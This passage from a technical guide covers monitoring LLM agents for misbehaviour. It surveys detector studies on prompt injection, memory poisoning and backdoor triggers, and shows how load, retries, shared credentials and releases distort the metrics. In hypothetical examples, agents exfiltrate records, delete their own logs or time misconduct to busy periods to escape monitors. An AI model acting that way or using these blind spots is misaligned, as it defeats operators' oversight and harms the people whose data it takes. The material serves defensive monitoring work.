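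- **Unwarranted continuation:** the agent carries on when the task is impossible or already finished.

The researchers made the examples by taking correct trajectories from 13 tasks, including mathematics, programming and web navigation, and changing one step in each. A language model then wrote the rest of the trajectory so that it followed from the error. The researchers therefore knew where each error was without labelling it by hand. They paired 31,742 faulty trajectories with their originals. Human reviewers checked a sample of 500 and agreed with 96.2% of the categories and 94.5% of the positions.

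Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on this collection. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for normal and faulty trajectories, rose from 70.4% to 81.8%. A model twice as large scored 67.9% without the training. Training improved error localisation more, from 5.5% to 53.8%. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the exact step and described content resembling the actual error. They added the second condition because models could score around 71.5% on position without identifying the error.

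Localisation would let an operator restart the agent from the step before the error, or let a reviewer open a long trajectory at the right place. At 54%, it is a useful hint for a reviewer but a risky basis for automatic rollback. It also transferred less well than detection to a new domain. Liu and colleagues trained without any tasks in which an agent acts in a simulated physical environment, then tested on those tasks. Detection macro-F1 was 83.1%, almost the same as with full training, but localisation fell from 52.5% to 38.3%.

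The categories describe poor work, so the detector is of limited use against misbehaviour. An agent that steals data by the shortest route and stops when finished commits none of these errors. A team could add examples of theft to the training data, but the detector would still depend on someone thinking of the right examples.

### Combining measurements with text

A team that has recorded the text of its sessions can give a detector both the text and the measurements. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* provides evidence that the text helps. It compares detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random attacked session scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Detectors given only tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments reached about 0.64. Embeddings of the arguments and responses raised this to 0.89, and ensembles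 of decision trees using the same embeddings reached 0.975. Part of the gain may have come from detectors learning one model's style, because all the attacked sessions came from GLM-4-Flash, while the harmless ones came from eight models.

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested the two kinds of input separately and together on multi-agent systems. Its detector has three autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input and rebuild it, and each uses reconstruction error as the score.

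- The first reads 35 **execution features** for each agent's run, including duration, gaps between steps, token counts, tool failures and repeated actions.
- The second reads **embeddings of the text** that the agents' language models write.
- The third takes the compressed output of the other two and learns which **combinations** are normal.

Solomon and colleagues tested seven applications, including a trip planner, a story writer and a property analyst, each with three to five agents. They recorded more than 2,000 harmless runs of each application. The test used 200 runs per scenario, half of them with a failure. The table gives results for the applications built on CrewAI, one of the two agent platforms tested, with GPT-4o mini as the model.

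| Failure | Execution features, F1 | Text, F1 | Combined, F1 | Combined, false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 12% |
| Bias | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 33% |
| Direct prompt injection (average of three attacks) | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 24% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 6% |
| Memory poisoning (false data in a source the agents consult) | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 65% |

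The combined detector has an average F1 of 0.75 and an average false positive rate of 27% if each of the three direct attacks counts separately. Flagging every run would give an F1 of 0.67, because half the runs contain a failure. The combined detector scores no higher than that on bias and lower on memory poisoning. Solomon and colleagues raised the memory poisoning score to 0.75 by feeding both kinds of input to a single autoencoder, but this slightly worsened the results for hallucination and bias.

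How the failures were produced explains much of the pattern. In the indirect attack, a malicious website lured the agent into following one deceptive link after another, which made the run long and repetitive and so easy to detect from execution features. LogBERT, an older detector that models the order of events in computer logs, also did well on this attack, with an F1 of 0.96. An injection that changed one payment in an otherwise normal session would leave far less to detect.

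One of the direct attacks similarly forced the agent to produce output in an invalid format, which used up time and tokens. Another fed it misinformation, and the third planted an instruction that took effect for an agent with a particular name. The combined detector's F1 was 0.89 for the invalid-format attack but 0.68 for the planted instruction. Solomon and colleagues produced hallucination and bias without injection by building two applications around question sets that tend to provoke them. None of the scenarios involved an agent that pursued a goal of its own and tried to avoid detection.

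They also chose each threshold by maximising F1 on validation runs, half of which contained known failures. A team without labelled failures couldn't repeat this step, and a threshold chosen on data with so many failures will usually flag too many normal runs in live use. At a false positive rate of 27%, the worked case would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day.

To reduce false alarms, Solomon and colleagues passed each flagged run to a classifying agent, a language model that reads the log and labels it as one of the five failure types or "benign". The monitor drops the alert if the label is "benign". They report that this cut the false positive rate by about 60% on average, with a slight loss of recall. In their figures for the combined detector on CrewAI, the average false positive rate fell from 28% to 10%, and average recall fell from 76% to 68%. The loss in recall ranged from one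 percentage point for the planted instruction to 17 for the exhausting attack.

The filter is a good use of a slow model because the model reads only the runs that a faster detector has flagged. The combined autoencoder took about 0.06 seconds per run, and adding the classifying agent raised the average to between 7 and 13 seconds in most scenarios. The agent's "benign" verdicts were more reliable than its diagnoses, since it labelled 95% of harmless runs correctly but mislabelled most hallucinations, indirect injections and poisonings. A false-positive rate of 10% still leaves 10,000 false alarms a day in the worked case.

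### New tools and unfamiliar settings

Learned detectors can fail suddenly when the agent's tools change. When Solomon and colleagues added a weather tool to the trip planner, the detector's false positive rate rose from 25% to 89%. Rewording an agent's description raised it only to 27%. After adding a tool, a team therefore needs to retrain the detector before relying on it again.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied this problem in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, using detectors they had trained. When fewer than about half of the tool calls used familiar tools, the detectors' ranking reversed. Unknown tool names had given some detectors inputs that their training never covered. Hiding tool names at random during training largely removed the reversal, and is an easy precaution for any detector that reads tool names.

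Changing the benchmark hurt performance more. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic trajectories, and tested them on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a security benchmark. AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. One of these detectors reached 0.996 when they trained and tested it on AgentDojo alone. They found that surface features, such as fixed attack phrases and the templates used to generate examples, separated attacked from harmless sessions within each benchmark.

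Even within one benchmark, a detector can score well by recognising tasks. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, the detector that did not use text reached an AUROC of 0.90 when training and test shared the same tasks, but 0.64 when the tasks differed. A team that buys or copies a trained detector should therefore expect to retrain it on its own agents, and should test it on tasks left entirely out of the training data.

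### Detectors that read a model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a large set of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers, for example to separate requests for help with an attack from ordinary ones. *GateWatch* (2026) points out that a probe can require much less computation than a second language model that reads the session, because the first model computes its activations anyway. It also reports that Google and Anthropic have explored probes for detecting misuse and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), research probes have detected deceptive intent, often earlier than classifiers that read text.

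A probe usually needs labelled examples of the behaviour it should detect. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, avoid this by describing only normal processing. Their method applies the idea of a z-score inside the model. It works as follows:

1. While the model reads a prompt, and before it writes anything, the detector takes the activations h at the last token and subtracts each layer from the next: δ = h(next layer) − h(this layer).
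2. It subtracts the normal mean from every number in δ and divides by the normal standard deviation, using 200 clean examples as the baseline.
3. It combines these values into one score per layer, then combines the layers into a single distance that allows for the way their scores usually vary together.
4. It blocks the reply if the distance exceeds a threshold meant to flag 10% of clean prompts.

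Min and colleagues tested the detector on four open models. The main tests used models with planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt. The detector missed an average of 0.7% to 4.2% of triggered prompts, depending on the model, excluding two cases in which the backdoor also affected ordinary prompts. With those included, the worst average is 9.4%. The detector also caught 92% to 100% of one family of role-play jailbreaks and every injected instruction written as plain text. Injected code in a programming task was harder to detect, with detection rates from 43% to 100%.

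In the backdoor tests by Min and colleagues, the false positive rate was between 12.5% and 15.7%, above the 10% target. These tests used single prompts, but an agent makes many model calls in a session, and false alarms add up. A monitor for agents would therefore need a much stricter threshold, and the published detection rates would not hold at that threshold.

The detector must also run alongside the model and read its activations, so an operator who uses a model through a supplier's interface can't use the detector unless the supplier runs it. An operator who hosts an open model can run it, and Min and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 0.1%.

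## How load, network conditions and concurrent activity distort the metrics

Apart from seasonal bands, the detectors described so far do not adjust for conditions outside the session. A busy server, a failing network or a second agent working on the same records can change almost every number they use, including duration, tool calls, tokens and cost. To distinguish these effects from misbehaviour afterwards, an operator needs a record of the conditions alongside each reading.

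### Load and queues

A server that is busy 90% of the time responds far more slowly than one that is busy half the time, even though each request needs the same work. The simplest queueing model shows why. Requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, and a single server handles them one at a time in order of arrival, taking S seconds each on average. Its utilisation, ρ = λ × S, is the share of time it is busy. A new request finds N others there on average, and each of them needs another S seconds, so the mean response time is:

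T = S + N × S

By Little's law, which holds for any stable queue, N = λ × T. Substituting this gives T = S + ρ × T, and therefore:

T = S / (1 − ρ)

With a service time of 2 seconds, the mean response time is 4 seconds at 50% utilisation, 10 seconds at 80% and 20 seconds at 90%. Going from 80% to 90% takes only three more requests a minute, 27 instead of 24.

As utilisation rises, the share of calls that exceed a fixed limit grows faster than the average response time. Response times in this model follow an exponential distribution, so at 50% utilisation one call in 1,000 takes longer than 27.6 seconds. If a team sets its limit at that level, 6.3% of calls exceed it at 80% utilisation and 25% at 90%.

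The model assumes that requests arrive independently, that service times are exponentially distributed and that the load stays steady long enough for response times to settle around an average. If every request took exactly 2 seconds, the mean response time at 80% utilisation would be 6 seconds instead of 10. If the standard deviation of service times were twice their mean, the mean response time would be 22 seconds. Agents also send calls in bursts rather than independently, and several servers sharing one queue cause less waiting than a single server at the same utilisation. The formula shows roughly how the curve is shaped, but a team should measure the actual curve on its own servers.

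A table copy that adds 8 seconds to a 4-second lookup is obvious on a quiet server but easy to miss on one where lookups average 20 seconds. The useful fields to record are the server's utilisation or queue length when the call began, and separate figures for the time spent waiting and the time spent working. Du, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *LatencyPrism* that the software that runs language models usually reports the two times as one figure.

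### Length, batching and caching in model servers

The queue formula fits a database better than a model server, which processes several requests together in a batch. *Beyond Microservices* (Scheinert, Becker and colleagues, 2026) lists this batching among the features that distinguish model servers from ordinary web services. The server can regroup requests within milliseconds, so a call that never waited in a queue may still slow down because other users' long prompts are in the same batch.

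Longer replies also take longer to generate. In the stock agent's session, the first model call produced 45 tokens in 1.8 seconds and the second produced 210 in 3.1 seconds. If we ignore the difference in input, each extra token took about 8 milliseconds, so a monthly forecast of 2,000 tokens would take about 17 seconds. A 10-second limit would flag every such forecast but miss a 45-token reply that took 9 seconds instead of 1.8. Du and colleagues describe the same problem with fixed limits in live services.

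Model servers also cache the results of processing recent text, such as the instructions at the start of every prompt. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 input tokens per call, 9,000 of them are cached, and the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens. The input then costs as much as 1,900 tokens at full price. If a restart or a quiet period empties the cache, the same input costs as much as 10,000 tokens at full price, more than five times the usual amount. A cost detector would raise an alert even though neither the agent's behaviour nor its token total had changed.

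A hijacked session can produce the same pattern, because documents an attacker has told the agent to collect will not be in the cache either. The number of cached tokens therefore explains the cost but doesn't rule out a hijacking. The operator also needs to know whether the cache was cold for other sessions at the time.

An operator that buys access to a model usually can't see the supplier's queue or batches. The nearest substitute is the time until the first part of the reply arrives, which includes any waiting and the processing of the prompt but little of the time spent generating the reply. An operator that runs its own model server can record more. Scheinert and colleagues recommend adding the model identifier, prompt length and GPU identifier to the server's logs.

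### Network failures and retries

When a tool call times out, the program around the model often repeats it without consulting the model. If each attempt fails with probability p and the program makes up to four, the expected number of attempts is:

1 + p + p² + p³

Each retry happens only if all earlier attempts have failed. Each call the agent requests produces an average of 1.02 attempts at a failure rate of 2% and 1.62 at 40%, so the count of tool calls rises by about 59% between those rates with no change in the agent's intent. With a 10-second timeout, failed attempts also lengthen each requested call by an average of 0.2 seconds at the 2% rate and 6.5 seconds at the 40% rate.

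This calculation assumes that attempts fail independently. In a complete outage they all fail together, so every call uses all four attempts. Retries can also multiply across layers of software. If the agent's program makes up to four attempts and the network library beneath it makes up to four for each of those, one requested call can produce 16 attempts.

Retries can then add enough load to cause further timeouts. A database that is 50% busy becomes about 80% busy if calls rise by 59% and each retry takes as much work as the original. By the queue formula, its mean response time rises from 4 seconds to 10. A monitor may flag sessions for duration, call count and repetition at once, and a reviewer may mistake these three effects of one network fault for independent pieces of evidence.

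A timeout does not always mean the action failed. If the stock agent submits an order and the confirmation is lost, a retry may place the order a second time. The result looks like the earlier case, in which a supplier's hidden instruction made the agent double its order. Repeated calls and errors can also come from an agent probing a system for weaknesses, which would be easy to overlook during an outage.

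To separate such cases, an operator should log the attempt number, error type, service address and whether the program or the model initiated the retry. Each automatic attempt should carry the identifier of the model's original tool call, so that counting distinct identifiers gives the number of calls the agent requested.

### Agents working at the same time

Agents that share credentials leave a single merged record in the systems they access. Suppose the wholesaler's stock, records and purchasing agents all log in to the database under one name. Within a minute, the stock agent looks up a supplier, the records agent corrects that supplier's bank details and the purchasing agent approves an order. The database log contains the sequence that looked like payment fraud in the earlier example, even though each agent did its normal work.

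Merging agents' activity under a shared account can also hide abnormal behaviour by one of them. Suppose ten agents each make an average of 50 database reads an hour, with a standard deviation of 10, and vary independently. One starts copying customer records and makes 110 reads in an hour, six standard deviations above its mean. The total for the shared account has a standard deviation of about 32, so the extra 60 reads put it only 1.9 standard deviations above normal, and a three-sigma limit misses them. Giving each agent its own credentials solves this. Where that is impossible, the program should pass the agent and session identifiers to the tool so that the tool's log includes them.

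Agents also compete for resources, as when the finance report slowed the stock agent's lookup. If a provider limits the tokens a shared account can use per minute, a burst from one agent can make other agents' calls fail. A monitor may then flag the agents whose calls failed, so it should also record how many tokens each agent used.

#### Conflicting reads and writes

An agent may read shared data, then spend seconds or minutes generating a response before it writes. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) studies the conflicts that arise when other agents change the data during that time. In Khan's example, a flight-booking agent reads a travel date of 14 June. While it drafts the request, the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent, and the first agent books the old date. A reviewer could conclude that the agent ignored an instruction, even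 though nothing malfunctioned.

Khan gives formal definitions of four such conflicts within one shared data store:

- **Stale generation:** an agent acts on a value that another agent changed after the first one read it.
- **Phantom tool:** an agent chooses a tool that disappears before the call. The failed call may look like an invented tool name or an attempt to reach something forbidden.
- **Causal cascade:** an agent relies on another agent's work after the system has cancelled that work.
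- **Tool-effect reordering:** actions take effect in a different order from the one the agent requested.

A fifth, split view, occurs when agents read different copies of the same data.

Reordering causes the most trouble for detectors that use sequences, because the trajectory may not show it. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, has a standard component that runs all the tool calls in one model reply at the same time. Khan tested it on a five-step database setup that ended with opening the database to live traffic. GPT-4o mini requested several steps at once in all 30 runs, and in 22 of them the steps took effect out of order. In some of those, live traffic started before the database existed. Across all the models tested, 33 replies contained several calls, and the message history still listed the results in the requested order for all of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one step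 at a time and never had the problem.

This test simulated the tool effects and delays, so it demonstrates a flaw in the component but doesn't measure how often the flaw causes harm. It gives operators a reason to log when each action took effect, because the order of messages in a trajectory does not reliably match the order of events.

Preventing conflicts between agents also changes the metrics. One method lets agents work freely, then repeats the work if their data changed in the meantime. In Khan's tests with deliberately heavy competition for the same data, cancelling 10% of attempts would raise token use by about 11%. Another method locks data while an agent uses it. On a task where three agents handled a support ticket, locks raised the average session cost by about 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A cost detector could flag a session merely because two agents needed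 the same record, which is why lock waits and cancelled attempts belong in the telemetry.

Khan's figures do not show how common these conflicts are in live use. Stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three workloads, but Khan warns that the design of the workloads produced these rates. In the third, two agents had to read the same document before either could change it, which guaranteed a conflict. In scenarios modelled on public example code, the rate was 90 in 100 sessions when agents shared a workspace and 0 in 500 when they didn't. Khan also searched a public collection of 1,242 agent traces and found no cases in the 600 that the software could read, but few of those traces contained shared data that makes a conflict possible.

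A stale value doesn't always affect the result. When Khan replaced the stale value with the updated one, the agent's decision changed in all 43 cases for an agent reviewing a document, in 18 of 33 for an agent resolving a ticket, and in none of 100 for an agent writing a definition. If a monitor flagged every stale read, many of its alerts would be for reads that made no difference to the decision.

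The same data can make deliberate misconduct look accidental. Khan notes that a trace may not distinguish a malicious or invented write from one based on a stale read. Recording which version of each shared record an agent read and wrote, and when, helps to tell them apart. If the agent read the current price and still submitted an old one, a stale read can't be the explanation.

### Changes in the tasks users send

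An average can change when the mix of tasks changes, even if the agent handles every task as before. Suppose short tasks take an average of 5 steps and long tasks 25. With 80% short tasks and 20% long ones, the overall average is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9 steps. If users start to send 40% short tasks and 60% long ones, the average rises to 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 25 = 17. A control chart would soon signal this increase, although the averages for short and long tasks are the same as before.

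A shift towards shorter tasks can hide a real problem. Suppose an agent begins copying extra files during long tasks, which now take 35 steps instead of 25. If long tasks fall from 20% to 13% of the total in the same week, the overall average stays at about 9 steps. Only a separate average for long tasks would reveal the change.

The operator should therefore record the task type, preferably from the user's request and before the agent acts. A label based on the agent's behaviour can conceal misbehaviour. If an agent asked to summarise one note reads the whole archive, a classifier that uses its tool calls may label the session "archive research", and the monitor would then compare it with sessions in which reading the archive is normal.

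### Time of day and new releases

Time of day affects metrics mostly because other confounds vary with it. Load follows working hours, users send different tasks at night, and scheduled jobs start at fixed times. Setting a separate normal range for each hour works while these patterns hold, but it causes false alarms on public holidays and when the clocks change, since a job scheduled in universal time then runs an hour early or late by local time. An attacker who knows the pattern can wait for the busiest hour. A team should log times in universal time with the local time zone, and keep a calendar of holidays, scheduled jobs and events such as the quarterly stock count.

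New releases usually cause sudden, lasting changes in the metrics. A different model may write longer answers or divide the same text into more tokens. A revised prompt may tell the agent to check its work, adding a step to every session. Changes to tools can be especially disruptive, as with the trip planner's weather tool. If the operator introduces a release gradually, old and new versions run side by side, and the overall average changes with each version's share of sessions, just as it does with the mix of tasks.

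A team may also dismiss an alert too quickly because it coincides with a release. If a new model takes illicit shortcuts, its metrics change on the day of the release, just as they would after a harmless update. Resetting the baseline that day would cause the shortcuts to be treated as normal behaviour. It is safer to review some sessions from the new version before resetting the baseline.

The monitor needs the versions of the agent, model, prompt and tools for each session, and the time of each release. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model name the program requested and the name of the model that produced the response, which is useful when a general name points to whichever version the supplier currently offers.

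### Faults in measurement

Clock skew, a difference between the clocks of two machines, can create anomalies that exist only in the telemetry. Suppose the stock agent's program records the start of a 0.4-second lookup and the database records its end. If the database clock runs 2 seconds ahead, the lookup appears to take 2.4 seconds, and if it runs 2 seconds behind, the lookup appears to finish before it starts. Skew can also make an order's approval appear to come before the check that should precede it. Measuring each duration on one machine avoids the timing errors, and recording the estimated offset between clocks helps establish the true order of events.

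Lost records affect sequence detectors more than they affect averages. If the telemetry system loses 10% of records at random, all three records of the fraud sequence survive 0.9³, or 73%, of the time, so a detector that needs all three misses 27% of cases. An agent will also appear to have skipped a required check in 10% of the sessions in which it carried one out. Losses tend to be worse under heavy load, when sessions may seem shorter and cheaper than they were because part of the record is missing.

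Numbering the records within each session makes gaps visible, and counting the dropped records shows how widespread the gaps are. A gap may be a technical fault, but an agent with access to its own logs could also have deleted the records. A gap in one session deserves a reviewer's attention if every other record arrives normally.

### How context and misbehaviour affect the same metric

Context and misbehaviour can both affect the same metric. Heavy load makes a session slow, and so does copying a large table. When a session is slow, evidence of one cause therefore leaves less reason to suspect the other.

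A calculation with invented figures shows how much a single context field can contribute. Suppose one session in 1,000 contains misbehaviour, and 90% of those sessions are slow. Load is heavy 10% of the time, independently of misbehaviour. Harmless sessions are slow 50% of the time under heavy load and 0.1% of the time otherwise. The probability that a slow session contains misbehaviour is then:

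- 1.7% if the load is unknown
- 47% if the load was normal
- 0.18% if the load was heavy

The same reading is a strong lead when load is light and almost no evidence when load is heavy. Heavy load does not show that a session is harmless, though, because the probability of misbehaviour is still 0.18%, slightly above the original 0.1%. To catch misbehaviour at busy times, a team needs another metric that load barely affects, such as the number of rows an agent retrieves.

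Context and misbehaviour can influence each other. An outage that makes a lookup fail can lead an agent to try another user's credentials, which explains the misbehaviour but doesn't excuse it. Misbehaviour can also change the context. An agent that copies an entire database may push utilisation to 90%, slowing its own session and everyone else's. If the monitor discounts all slow sessions during heavy load, it discounts that agent's too. Any method that adjusts readings for context needs to avoid this mistake, which it can do by recording how much of the load each agent caused.

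### Kinds of context

Research on monitoring machine-learning models offers a way to check whether a list of context fields is complete. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, reviewed 94 studies that use context, which they define as information beyond a model's inputs, predictions and correct answers. They illustrate its value with a model that predicts which customers will leave an online shop. An alert reports a sudden drop in page visits by younger users, and there are three possible causes:

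- A marketing campaign has attracted older shoppers for a while, so the team can wait.
- A competitor's sale has changed how younger customers behave, so the model needs retraining.
- A change in the data format has corrupted the input, so engineers need to repair it.

The page-visit figures are the same under each explanation, so the engineer needs the campaign calendar, market news and the data pipeline's error logs to choose between them.

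Leest and colleagues classify context in three ways. The first is by the system it describes, either the natural system (the outside world that generates the data) or the technical system (the software that processes the data and uses the predictions). The second is by the aspect of that system, as listed in the table below with examples for the wholesaler's agents. A study can appear in more than one row.

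| Aspect | Studies | Natural system | Technical system |
|---|---|---|---|
| State: conditions at the moment | 39 | Today is a public holiday | The database is 90% busy |
| Structure: groups and connections | 34 | Buyers in shops and in restaurants send different requests | Three agents share one account |
| Properties: what should happen | 45 | Orders rise before a holiday | A lookup should return within a second |

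The third is the form of the information. Seventy-eight studies used formal context, such as measurements, probabilities and logical rules, while 26 used informal context, such as diagrams, log entries and written notes. Only four used notices about changes to data processing, although such a notice may be the quickest way to explain an alert after a release. Leest and colleagues describe a team that sets up a bot to forward announcements of database changes from its chat system. They also cite practitioners' reports that monitoring knowledge often exists only in chats and personal notes, where other teams can't find it.

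The survey covers peer-reviewed work from 2009 to 2024 on machine-learning models in general, so applying its classes to agents is an extrapolation. Its counts measure researchers' interest and provide little evidence about which kinds of context prevent the most false alarms. The classification is still useful for checking whether a team is missing any kind of context. A team that only measures its own servers, for example, will have no data on its users, the connections between agents or planned events.

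### Fields to record

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists attributes for some of what a monitor needs, including agent versions, model names and token counts, but none for queue length, retry attempts, credentials or task type. Operators have to add these themselves or take them from other telemetry.

Some telemetry fields may exist but be empty. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, the software that produces the telemetry should fill in the conversation identifier when it is readily available, and developers who manage the conversation history themselves may add it. A team should check this field first, because without it a monitor may be unable to group calls into sessions.

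| Circumstance | Record beside the metric | OpenTelemetry attribute for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Utilisation or queue length at the start of each call; waiting and working time separately | None for the queue; `gen_ai.response.time_to_first_chunk` is a partial substitute for streamed replies |
| Length and caching | Input, output and cached tokens | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.cache_read.input_tokens` |
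| Network and upstream services | Attempt number, error type, service address, source of the retry | `error.type` and `server.address` (general attributes that the agent conventions include); none for the attempt or its source |
| Shared accounts and resources | Agent, session, credentials, each agent's share of the load or quota | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.conversation.id`; none for credentials or shares |
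| Conflicting reads and writes | Version of each shared record, time each action took effect, lock waits, cancelled attempts | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` links an action to its request; none for the rest |
| Task mix | Task type, assigned from the request | None; `gen_ai.workflow.name` or `gen_ai.prompt.name` can help if each task type has its own |
| Time of day | Universal time, local time zone, calendar of holidays and scheduled jobs | None for the calendar; spans already carry times |
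| Releases | Versions of the agent, model, prompt and tools; release times | `gen_ai.agent.version`, `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model`; none for tool versions or release times |
| Measurement faults | Record number within the session, count of dropped records, clock offset | None |

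## Comparing each reading with what its context predicts

Once a monitor has a record of the circumstances, it can compare each reading with the value expected at that moment. The conditional baseline supplies the expected value, and the residual is the observed value minus the expected one. Dividing the residual by the normal spread in the same context gives a score:

z = (observed − expected in this context) / standard deviation in this context

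Suppose the stock agent's sessions average 4 seconds when load is low, with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds, and 20 seconds when load is high, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds. Load is low 90% of the time. The table compares three detectors on two sessions.

| Session | Fixed limit of 15 seconds | z-score from one baseline for all sessions | z-score from the conditional baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
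| 23 seconds at high load | Alert | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 9 seconds at low load | No alert | 0.7 | 6.25 |

The first session is ordinary for a busy period, but the second took more than twice as long as it should have. The fixed limit flags the first and misses the second. So does the three-sigma limit on the single baseline, because mixing the two conditions produces a mean of 5.6 seconds and a standard deviation of about 5 seconds.

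The spread, like the mean, has to depend on context. If the monitor used a spread of 3 seconds for both conditions, the 9-second session would score only 1.7. If it used 0.8 seconds for both, the 23-second session would score 3.75 and cause a false alarm.

Even with this adjustment, a table copy that adds 8 seconds to an average session stands out less at high load, where it scores 2.7 instead of 10.

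### The case for conditional detection and its costs

Song, Wu and colleagues argued in *Conditional Anomaly Detection* (2007) that finding the hardest anomalies often matters less than reporting interesting ones, because people stop using software that keeps flagging unremarkable data. Their method, as described in *Wisdom of the Contexts* (2021), models contexts and behaviour as two sets of overlapping clusters, then learns which kinds of behaviour go with which kinds of context. A record is anomalous if its behaviour is unlikely in its context.

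Müller (2025), in *Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, makes the practical case for this comparison, drawing on work with customers of a cloud provider. Müller uses ice-cream sales and temperature to distinguish two kinds of detector. A detector that looks for rare combinations of the two would flag very high sales in a heatwave, while one that looks for sales that are unusual given the temperature would not. Both should raise an alert if a circus comes to town and sales soar on a mild day.

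According to Müller, operators usually need to know whether a metric is unusual for its context, but research on time series addresses only whether it is unusual by itself. Operators may want to know that too, as the wholesaler's engineers do when the database is slow.

Even a very flexible model can miss abnormal readings if it isn't told the context. A model of all the stock agent's response times could learn that they cluster around 4 and 20 seconds, and flag a 9-second session because it falls between the two. It would still miss an 18-second session at low load, since 18 seconds is common when load is high. Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues (2026) make this argument in general form in *Out of Context*. A model can describe the overall distribution accurately and still fail to recognise a reading that is abnormal only in its context, and making the model larger doesn't change what it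 is trained to estimate.

*Out of Context* also answers the objection that conditional models are complex and need data from every operating condition. It argues that teams with unconditional models already have to account for context by adjusting thresholds and retraining whenever conditions change. Any detector also needs data covering the normal range of conditions, or it will treat a new one as an anomaly. This is a reasonable reply, but it comes from a position paper without experiments, which doesn't show how much work and data each approach takes. Müller adds that suitable test data is scarce and suggests relabelling existing collections.

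Some anomalies don't depend on context. Wilkinghoff and colleagues accept that a simpler unconditional detector may be better for detecting breaches of a limit that holds in all conditions. For example, if an agent may never spend more than $100 in a session, its monitor needs a fixed $100 threshold, however busy the servers are.

### Separate baselines for each group

The simplest conditional baseline divides sessions into groups, such as stock lookups at low load, and keeps a mean and standard deviation for each. Thirty sessions per group are enough for a rough start. With that many, if the readings are independent and normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.8 to 1.3 times the estimate.

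Each added factor multiplies the number of groups. Three levels of load, eight task types, four periods of the week and three agent versions make 288 combinations. An agent with 2,000 sessions a day would produce 30 sessions for each combination in just over four days if the sessions were spread evenly, but some combinations will be rare. A combination that accounts for 1 session in 10,000 comes up every five days on average and takes about five months to reach 30.

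Broader groups gather data faster but can hide anomalies. Müller illustrates this with bicycle hire in New York. Hourly counts show a clear pattern at a busy station, but a quiet one has so few rentals that only daily counts are usable. If the monitor used daily counts for both, it would miss two days when the busy station's rush came on a weekend morning instead of a workday evening.

Setting a strict threshold takes far more data than estimating a mean. The budget of 50 alerts in the earlier example required about 7,500 harmless sessions, which few groups would have. A team can instead pool the z-scores from all groups and set one threshold. This works if extreme z-scores are about equally common in every group, which the team can check in the largest groups.

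#### Rare combinations

A small group can borrow from a broader estimate. One common formula weights the group's own mean by its number of sessions, n:

expected = (n × group mean + k × broader estimate) / (n + k)

The constant k sets how many sessions a group needs before its own average outweighs the broader estimate. With k = 20, five sessions averaging 12 seconds and a broader estimate of 8 seconds give an expected value of 8.8 seconds. After 200 sessions with the same average, the expected value is 11.6 seconds. The monitor should also use a wider spread for small groups, because their expected values are less certain.

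*Robust Contextual Outlier Detection* (2016) presents a method for the same problem. It uses both the average behaviour of records with a similar context and a regression fitted to all records. The regression can still make a prediction when similar records are scarce.

A monitor can also compare a reading with the most similar normal cases instead of defining groups. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) do this in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* to explain which sensor caused an anomaly in an industrial system. They leave out the sensor they are examining when they search for similar periods, so its abnormal reading cannot influence the comparison. An agent monitor could find the 50 past sessions closest in load, task and time, ignoring the metric it is about to judge. The search always returns 50 sessions, even if none is close, so the monitor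 should also record how close they are.

Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis*, a guide to finding unusual account activity in the company's logs, handles accounts with little history separately. Its sample code calculates z-scores only for accounts with enough days of data. If an account's daily total has never varied, the code sets its z-score to 0. An integration that reads exactly 500 rows every day could read a million without triggering this check, though a fixed limit would catch it.

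When a session's context is missing, it is safer to compare the session with a broad baseline and mark the context as unknown. Wilkinghoff and colleagues point out that scoring it against every group and keeping the best match hides anomalies. For example, an 18-second session at low load would match the high-load group and pass. Keeping the worst match instead would flag nearly every session.

### Regression

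A regression predicts a metric from several context variables at once, so it doesn't need a separate baseline for every combination. A simple one for the stock agent might be:

expected duration = a + b × load from other agents + c × items in the buyer's request

The coefficients a, b and c come from fitting the model to past sessions. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 10 to 20 observations per coefficient, so a small linear model can start with fewer than a hundred sessions. These sessions must cover the range of conditions, because sessions from quiet mornings contain almost no information about busy afternoons.

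A straight line also fits poorly at high load, because waiting times rise steeply as a server approaches full use. A team can replace load with 1 / (1 − utilisation), from the queue formula, or use decision trees, which can fit curves without a formula. Trees need more data and can't extend a trend beyond the range they were trained on. If the busiest training period had 80% utilisation, a tree will predict about the same duration at 95% as at 80%, and the monitor will raise false alarms.

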